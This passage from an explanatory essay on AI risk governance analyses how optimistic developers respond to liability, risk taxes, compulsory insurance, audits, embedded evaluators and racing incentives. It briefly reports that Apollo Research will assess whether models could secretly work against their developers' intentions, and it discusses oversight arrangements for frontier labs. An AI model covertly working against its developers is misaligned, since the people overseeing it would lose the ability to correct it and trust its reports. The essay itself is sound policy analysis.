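The developer that believes the risk is a fifth of its true level saves $1.6 billion on safety but adds $4 billion of expected harm. Liability still achieves about 64 percent of the possible benefit, because a selfish developer without it would spend nothing on safety and leave the risk at the full 10 percent.

A developer that overrates its own safety work makes a similar error. Suppose it correctly estimates the initial risk at 10 percent but thinks each dollar of safety spending is twice as effective as it is. It stops spending at $1.5 billion, believing it has cut the risk to 0.5 percent, when the true figure is 2.2 percent.

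A negligence rule, under which a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law required, can work better than strict liability when developers are mildly optimistic. Suppose the courts require the best level of spending, $2.3 billion. Under strict liability, a developer that thinks the risk is half its true size would spend $1.6 billion and expect to pay another $1 billion in damages. Under negligence, it can avoid all damages by spending $2.3 billion, which is cheaper, so it takes full care. In this model, so does any developer whose estimate is more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the true risk. A developer whose estimate is a fifth of the true risk would still spend less than the courts require and risk paying damages.

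But the courts would have to know the right level of care. Trout notes that in practice they tend to compare a company with the best practices in its industry. If the whole industry is too optimistic, that standard will be too low.

### Who enters when developers have to pay?

Liability also affects who builds. Suppose three developers could each build a system with a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Each would gain $2 billion, and nobody else would gain anything. They estimate the risk at 5, 2.5 and 1 percent, so under strict liability they expect to pay $5 billion, $2.5 billion and $1 billion. Only the most optimistic developer builds, because it expects a net gain of $1 billion. At the true risk, society's expected net loss is $3 billion.

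Without liability, all three developers would build, and society's expected loss would be $9 billion if the risks are additive. Liability therefore prevents most of the expected loss, but it also selects more strongly for optimists. The average risk estimate among the developers that build falls from 2.8 percent to 1 percent, even though no developer's own estimate changes.

The public may gain very little from liability if the market has room for only one system and somebody will build it either way. The developer that sees the least reason to spend money on safety will be the one that builds it.

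Underestimating the risk can also affect how widely a company uses AI. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a company that knows what a breach would cost it may deploy less of a more capable system, because the system needs broader access to the company's data and could do more damage. A company that underestimated the damage would be less likely to limit deployment in this way.

### Larger damages and companies that can't pay

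Economists often recommend multiplying damages when people who cause harm tend to get away with it. If the authorities catch only one polluter in five, each one caught should pay five times the harm it caused. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that thinks the risk is a fifth of its actual size. With fivefold damages, the developer in the entry example would expect to pay $5 billion and would stay out.

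But no single multiplier is right for developers with different beliefs. In the care example, fivefold damages would lead a developer with accurate beliefs to overspend on safety by $1.6 billion. Society would lose $0.8 billion, only a third of what it loses when a developer estimates the risk at a fifth of its true level and pays ordinary damages. In the entry example, any developer that put the risk below 0.4 percent would still build, and no multiplier would deter one that was certain its system was safe.

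Large damages also do little to deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay them in full. If a developer has $20 billion and a catastrophe does $100 billion of harm, the developer can lose only a fifth of the damage. Even with accurate beliefs, it would take as little care as a developer that could pay in full but estimated the risk at a fifth of its true level. If it also underestimates the risk by that much, it counts only a twenty-fifth of the expected harm and, in the care example, spends nothing on safety. Multiplying the damages by five doesn't change this, because the developer already can't pay the original damages.

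Trout once treated this as the main problem with AI liability, as Weil did, but changed his mind. He considered a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay it, while many start-ups probably couldn't. He wrote in 2025, and some of his figures are out of date. Anthropic, for instance, has since gone public.

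Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies always had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks the race for market share and overconfidence matter more. This is only an intuition, but it is a fair challenge to the idea that making developers hold more cash would make them careful. A start-up that is losing money may also worry far more about falling behind its rivals than about an unlikely lawsuit.

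### Weil's damages for near misses

The worst catastrophes would leave no court to award damages, or nobody to collect them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He would have courts make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident occurs, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims.

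Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a separate 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but victims could never collect $1 trillion in damages. A court could make the developer face the same expected cost by adding $50 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, since 2 percent of $50 billion is $1 billion.

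Punitive damages for smaller accidents could partly solve the problem of mistaken beliefs, because they depend on the court's estimate of the catastrophe risk rather than the developer's. A developer that thinks the catastrophe is impossible may still accept that it has a 2 percent chance of a smaller accident, and it would then expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages. Developers are also more likely to judge the risk of smaller accidents correctly, since some have already happened. But if the developer also estimates the accident risk at a fifth of its true level, it will expect to pay only $200 million.

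The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, so compensation alone would have given developers little reason to change. Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing such a case could also have considered how much worse the accident might have been. The court would have had to estimate the probability of a kind of accident that had never happened, and the experts on each side would have disagreed enormously.

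The proposal could also encourage developers to prevent small accidents without preventing large ones. In the example, a developer might cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 0.2 percent by isolating its test systems better. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.1 percent. The public would also lose most of its warnings. Weil acknowledges this danger in an online comment, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

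Weil's plan would require changes to the law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, he writes that American law falls short partly because victims have to prove negligence. He still wants liability to be more than a stopgap until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk that developers impose on others. This is a good argument about externalities, but it is weaker when a developer would happily accept full liability because it expects never to pay.

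### Taxes before and after the harm

A risk tax charges a developer for the expected harm from its system. Whether it corrects optimism depends on who makes the estimate and when the developer pays. The table shows what the three developers in the entry example would expect to pay if each charge were the only one:

| Charge | Developer that believes 5% | Believes 2.5% | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
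| Strict liability, or a tax due only after harm | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Advance tax on the developer's own estimate | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Advance tax on an authority's estimate of 5% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Advance tax on an authority's estimate of 1.5% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Since each developer gains $2 billion from building, only an advance tax based on the correct risk estimate stops all three. A tax based on the developer's own estimate has the same flaw as liability, and also rewards a developer for reporting a lower risk than it believes. An advance tax also works on companies that would be unable to pay damages later, because the government collects while they still have the money.

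However, a tax based on a bad official estimate can be worse than liability. If the authority puts the risk at 1.5 percent, all three developers pay the tax and build, and the expected loss to society is $9 billion instead of $3 billion. Under liability, the two less optimistic developers would have acted on their own risk estimates and not built. The result of replacing liability with a tax therefore depends heavily on whose estimate the government uses.

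The tax also has to fall as a developer becomes safer. If the authority can measure the remaining risk, the developer in the care example will spend $2.3 billion on safety whatever it believes about the risk, because each extra dollar up to that point saves it more than a dollar in tax. A flat charge would affect only whether it builds. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for instance, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout thinks such funds produce the worst moral hazard, in which companies take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage.

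Nuclear power offers some evidence about charges paid only after harm. A 1975 change to US law requires all US nuclear operators to share the excess cost of a major accident at any plant, but only after it happens. According to Trout, the operators didn't set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they also began paying some premiums in advance. The accident itself may have frightened them into policing one another, so this history doesn't show how much the timing of the payments mattered.

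### Should governments tax the risk or limit it?

Even an accurate tax on risk does not correct a developer's optimism about profit. If one of the three developers wrongly expects to earn $6 billion from its system instead of $2 billion, it will pay the $5 billion tax and build. A limit on the number of systems, or on the computing power used to train them, would constrain the developer regardless of what it believed.

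Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure what it will cost companies to cut back, a limit tends to work better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the cost of each further cut, and a tax tends to work better if the cost rises faster.

A limit may suit AI better than a tax if systems become much more dangerous once they pass some level of capability. A tax set slightly too low could then let developers go far beyond that level, while a limit set slightly too high would let them go only a little beyond it. If the danger rises steadily instead, a tax has the advantage of letting the most valuable projects continue. The government needs an estimate of the risk to set either a tax or a limit.

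A limit also doesn't determine who gets to build. Suppose the government auctions a single permit to the three developers and holds the winner strictly liable. The developer that puts the risk at 1 percent would pay up to $1 billion for the permit, while the other two wouldn't bid because they expect to lose money. The permit would go to the developer that most underestimates the risk, which is another form of the winner's curse. An advance tax based on an official risk estimate would remove this bias, though a developer that overestimated its profits could still outbid the others.

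Governments could also charge for the wrong thing. In Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one raises welfare, but a charge on the other lowers it, because each charge also changes investment elsewhere. He also finds that when companies spend more on checking what their AI agents do, people aren't always better off, because wages and profits change too, though a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can help. The investors in his model know the true risk, so these difficulties would remain even if nobody were too optimistic.

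### Why optimists buy too little insurance

Insurance could replace a developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. The developer would pay a regular premium based on that estimate instead of an uncertain future bill.

The developers that most need insurance are the least likely to buy it. If the risk is 5 percent, $20 billion of cover should cost at least $1 billion. A developer that puts the risk at 1 percent will think the policy is worth $200 million and turn it down. Trout adds that people often round very small probabilities down to zero, or judge the average risk correctly but think their own is lower. Managers make these mistakes too, though older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to handle rare risks better. A judgment-proof company has another reason not to buy insurance, since it would be paying to cover damages it could never pay itself.

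Voluntary insurance may attract mainly careful developers. Trout cites a study of American motorists in which safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount. Drivers became 30 percent safer when monitored, but monitoring had no effect on those who refused it.

For these reasons, Trout wants governments to make insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from a larger insurance market, though he says it did not fund the research. He opposes compulsory cover for small accidents, which start-ups like his employer already insure, because he sees little sign that the market is failing there. Weil favours compulsory insurance too. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes his plan to require more cover for models with more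 dangerous capabilities.

### What would compulsory insurance do?

Trout would apply the insurance requirement only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, and insurers could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, which they normally exclude. A developer could not buy the cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary would do little to correct the parent's biases.

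The premium alone might not stop the most optimistic of the three developers. For $2 billion of cover, priced correctly at 5 percent, it would pay $100 million. It would still be liable for the other $98 billion of harm, but it expects that liability to cost only 1 percent of that amount, or $980 million. Its total expected cost is $1.08 billion, well below its $2 billion gain, so it builds. It would stay out only if it had to buy about $25 billion of cover, which is more than Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide. If the insurer charged 10 percent instead of 5 to allow for uncertainty, a requirement of about $11 billion would be enough to keep it out.

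Much of the effect would therefore have to come from insurers' other powers. They can inspect a company, insist on particular safeguards and refuse to cover it. If insurance is compulsory, a refusal would stop the developer even if it thought its system was safe.

Competition among insurers could bring back the winner's curse. If five insurers estimate the risk from the same system, the developer will probably buy from the one with the lowest estimate. Trout argues that established insurers have learned to charge more for uncertain risks, but he expects competitors in a new market to cut prices to win customers. His version of compulsory insurance would probably produce a single insurer, because few companies would want to cover such large and unfamiliar risks.

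Trout would prefer that insurer to be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. If the developers failed to create one, the government would force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price. A mutual would have access to the developers' expertise and could fund safety research that benefits all of them. But its owners would be the developers, whose risk estimates are in doubt. He would require it to have a high financial rating, partly so that it could resist pressure to set premiums too low.

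Overplacement might help a mutual insurer. The ten developers from earlier each put their own risk at 2 percent and each rival's at 6. If the other nine set each member's premium, they would base it on the 6 percent figure. This would not work if all ten shared a mistake about the technology, or if they agreed to set low premiums for one another.

American nuclear operators have a mutual insurer that covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that inspects plants. The institute once forced out two senior executives at a plant owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the industry an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but stresses that this self-regulation depends on a government agency that can revoke licences. Operators already had liability cover from another insurer before the accident at Three Mile Island,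 and it didn't prevent that accident, although nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without it.

### When insurers and regulators are wrong too

Insurers have a mixed record with rare disasters. Cyber insurers coped well with the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion of insured losses, and paid out only 32 percent of their premium income that year. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. But insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised terrorism insurers. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they know it exists, and badly when they haven't thought of it. He adds that neither markets nor governments foresaw the lockdowns or the 2001 attacks.

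People have been warning about AI catastrophes for years, so insurers can at least identify the risk, but estimating its probability is much harder. If insurers disagreed as widely as the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whose estimates were 0.12 and 20 percent, what they considered a fair price for $2 billion of cover would range from $2.4 million to $400 million. Insurers would learn as little as developers do from years without a disaster, so they couldn't tell from their profits which price was right.

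Two critics of Trout's approach, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, because cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their own customers. Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers could still charge more to companies that operate at a larger scale. That would discourage developers from deploying too much, even if it didn't make them more careful.

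Governments also have trouble pricing risk. The American flood insurance programme has struggled to match its premiums to the risk, and the federal schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge roughly flat rates. Companies would lobby over an AI tax, and the authority setting it might have to rely on developers for much of its evidence.

An official estimate of the risk doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on a very optimistic developer's, provided it errs on the high side. In the care example, an authority could overestimate the risk almost 29-fold before the wasted safety spending cost society as much as a developer's fivefold underestimate. But that comparison assumes that the developer will build the system however high the tax is. Suppose a system would bring a gain of $2 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion.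 An authority that put the risk at 5 percent would charge $5 billion, and nobody would build the system.

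## What could stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone?

Under liability or a tax, a developer willing to pay can still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues look for ways to stop one mistaken estimate from deciding the outcome. Under their principle of conformity, people should reduce how often they act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. This applies both to carrying out a project and to blocking one.

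People can follow the principle of conformity by sharing their evidence, correcting their own estimates or letting a group or institution decide. The first two methods change what they believe, but the third only requires them to accept the decision, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

### Sharing evidence

If five actors with independent errors pool everything they know about a harmful project with *V\** = −1, their best joint estimate is the average of their five estimates. Acting on that average cuts the chance that the project wrongly goes ahead from 58 percent to about 1 percent.

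Pooling estimates works less well when the actors share errors. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, acting on the average estimate still leaves about a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead.

The actors may also not know who else could act, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They can't consult every other virologist without spreading the discovery. An AI company with a powerful new training method has a similar problem, because a rival that understood the method well enough to judge its dangers could also use it.

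### Correcting for being the most hopeful

A developer can also correct her estimate without hearing from the others. Her decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else declines, so she should judge what the project is worth assuming her estimate is the highest, as a careful bidder does in an auction.

The most optimistic of the ten teams puts the risk at 3 percent. Suppose it knows that there are ten teams and that their errors are independent, with a spread of about 0.56 in log-odds, but has no other information about the risk. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates falls about 0.86 below the true value in log-odds. Adding 0.86 to the log-odds of 3 percent gives a corrected estimate of 6.8 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold. The team therefore declines, without having seen the other nine estimates.

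Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of a project's value should be before she goes ahead. A lone actor should require an estimate above 0, but each of two actors should require 0.54, and each of four should require 1. The calculation assumes that project values and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that the errors are independent, and that all the actors know these facts, know how many actors there are and use the same threshold.

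With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a project with *V\** = −1 goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent. The chance that a project with *V\** = +1 goes ahead falls only from 99.9 to 94 percent, because one sufficiently optimistic actor can still start it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an early version of the paper, describes a cruder correction for actors who can't put a number on a project's value. Each actor sees only a green or a red light, and either light is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five actors, and good and bad projects are equally common. If everyone who sees a green light acts, 76 percent of bad projects go ahead. If each actor who sees a green light acts at random with a 43 percent chance, the share of bad projects that go ahead also falls to 43 percent, while 86 percent of good projects still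 happen.

These corrections work fully only if every actor makes them. With five actors, the best threshold is about 1.13, which leaves an 8 percent chance that a project with *V\** = −1 goes ahead. If one of the five ignores the correction, the chance rises to 21 percent. In AI, the developer most likely to ignore it is one that is confident its low estimate of risk is accurate. The correction also assumes that estimates are right on average, so it doesn't fix a mistake that the whole industry shares.

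### Handing over the decision

Almost any rule that names a single decision-maker would remove the bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. But that person may be wrong, and a vote makes use of what everybody knows. The table compares several rules for five actors with independent errors:

| Rule | Harmful project (*V\** = −1) goes ahead | Good project (*V\** = +1) doesn't |
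|---|---|---|
| Anyone can go ahead | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Anyone can, if her estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| The average estimate decides | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Giving every actor a veto blocks almost all harmful projects but also more than half of the good ones. Requiring four votes out of five is less extreme, but if all projects were either harmful or good in this way, it would do better than a simple majority only when more than about 84 percent of them were harmful.

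Voters also have to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might reasonably exclude the fifth from the vote, partly to give nations a reason to accept votes they lose. The same argument would apply to an AI company that wanted a say in the industry's pace but kept the right to ignore the group's decision.

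When a real vote is impossible, an AI developer can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. This helps only if the developer realises that it is unusually optimistic. If it assumes that its rivals privately share its optimism, it would expect them to approve and go ahead anyway.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. This is encouraging, but AI companies have far more money at stake, and their rivals may gain a lasting lead while they wait.

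Actors can also defer to existing laws, but a national law can shift the curse to countries instead of removing it. If each country decides for itself, the one that thinks most highly of a project is the most likely to allow it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers, governments and outside researchers introduced or proposed several checks on frontier AI in 2026. Most of them could change what a developer believes, but few would take the decision away from it:

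| Arrangement | Does it correct beliefs? | Does it move the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the developer accepts what they find | No |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes, if audits produce new evidence | Only if a failed audit can stop the developer |
| White House accord | Not by itself | No |
| Safety cases before training | Partly | Only if somebody else has to approve them |

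Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR office space, laptops and tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

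METR had already shown that an outsider can challenge a developer's estimate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was poor evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a regulator can order a bank to change course, while METR can publish a warning but Anthropic still decides whether to act on it.

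OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. In November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

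Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee-level" access. But OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. If a company controls much of what its assessors see, a favourable report gives the public less reason to lower its estimate of the risk.

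Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. If the remaining staff become afraid to speak, evaluators could miss the evidence that would correct an optimistic estimate.

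Money may also affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

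### Who can refuse permission?

In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an auditor's conclusion can proceed anyway. The accord may still have an indirect effect, since OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under it.

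Illinois has passed a law requiring AI audits, and a company can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a promise. But an audit takes the decision away from a developer only if a bad result has consequences. An auditor has a veto if the developer needs its approval, but if it can only report problems, it is in the same position as METR at Anthropic.

OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Writing one may expose a weak assumption and so correct the developer's beliefs. But an optimistic developer that judges its own case will probably be satisfied too easily. Requiring the case before training at least means someone examines the danger before the system exists.

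Review is a weaker check when developers can choose their own auditors. Suppose five developers can each carry out a harmful project with *V\** = −1, and each needs one auditor's approval. Developers and auditors make independent errors of the same typical size. If each developer has one assigned auditor, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls from 58 percent without auditors to 12 percent. If each developer can try five auditors and use any approval it gets, the chance is 38 percent. The most optimistic auditors then decide, much as the most willing journal decided whether the horsepox paper appeared.

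A single authority that made one decision for all five developers would reduce the chance to 9 percent. It would also stop a good project with *V\** = +1 about 16 percent of the time. And if the authority were national, it could not stop foreign developers.

### When would selfish companies slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit might slow down with no authority over them. In their September 2026 model, each company can change its development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Once the more capable system is above the threshold, a disaster can occur at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

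One unit of progress raises a company's profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is lower than this, both companies find the extra growth worth the danger and cannot sustain pacing.

Above that figure, both companies would be better off if both paced. But a company that expects its rival to race regardless has more to lose by slowing down. It gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth, because its rival's racing hurts its profits as much as before. Both can therefore keep racing until the hazard exceeds this higher figure.

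Suppose *α* is 40 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent a year, *g* is one half, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The two cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year. Below 10 percent the companies race, and above 20 percent both racing permanently is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible, and the companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away.

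Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a company gives up less speed by staying on the threshold. If *g* rises to three quarters, the cutoffs fall to 5 and 10 percent.

Under this kind of restraint, each company slows down because it expects to earn more that way, so it would ignore the public's losses. In the example, both companies would race at a hazard of 8 percent a year, which hardly anyone else would accept. The restraint also doesn't correct anyone's beliefs or move the decision to others.

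### What if the companies disagree about the danger?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the true hazard. Roussel and colleagues similarly assume that both states in their model agree on how bad losing control would be. They leave different beliefs to future work, but expect them to affect when a pause makes sense.

Suppose each company in the example uses its own estimate of the hazard, with one putting it at 25 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. The average is 15 percent, high enough for pacing to be possible. But the second company expects to earn more by racing whatever its rival does, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. The more worried company can slow down, but that stops lowering the risk once the optimist is ahead, because the danger depends on the more capable system.

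Pacing is therefore possible only if both companies' estimates are above 10 percent. The more optimistic company again decides for everyone, though this time neither company is acting for the common good. But the two estimates don't have to match. Evidence that raised the more optimistic company's estimate from 5 to 12 percent could make pacing possible even if its rival's estimate also rose.

Secrecy makes a small belief gap more dangerous, because a company that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose the companies in the example can hide their progress until they deploy a system, and discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The table shows how long the delay before deployment can be before a company would rather break away than keep pacing:

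| Company's estimate of the hazard | Longest delay at which it keeps pacing |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 3 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | 3 years |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased systems. This could make pacing possible without changing either company's estimate of the danger. But the rival has to quickly learn what the evaluator sees. A report published six months after a breakthrough would come too late to restrain the company at 10.5 percent.

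The companies might also disagree about where the safety threshold is, although the model assumes they both know. A company that thinks safety research is going well would believe it could safely move faster. A more worried rival would see the faster pace as cheating and might start racing in response. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree in advance on tests that show when either may move on, and on who runs them.
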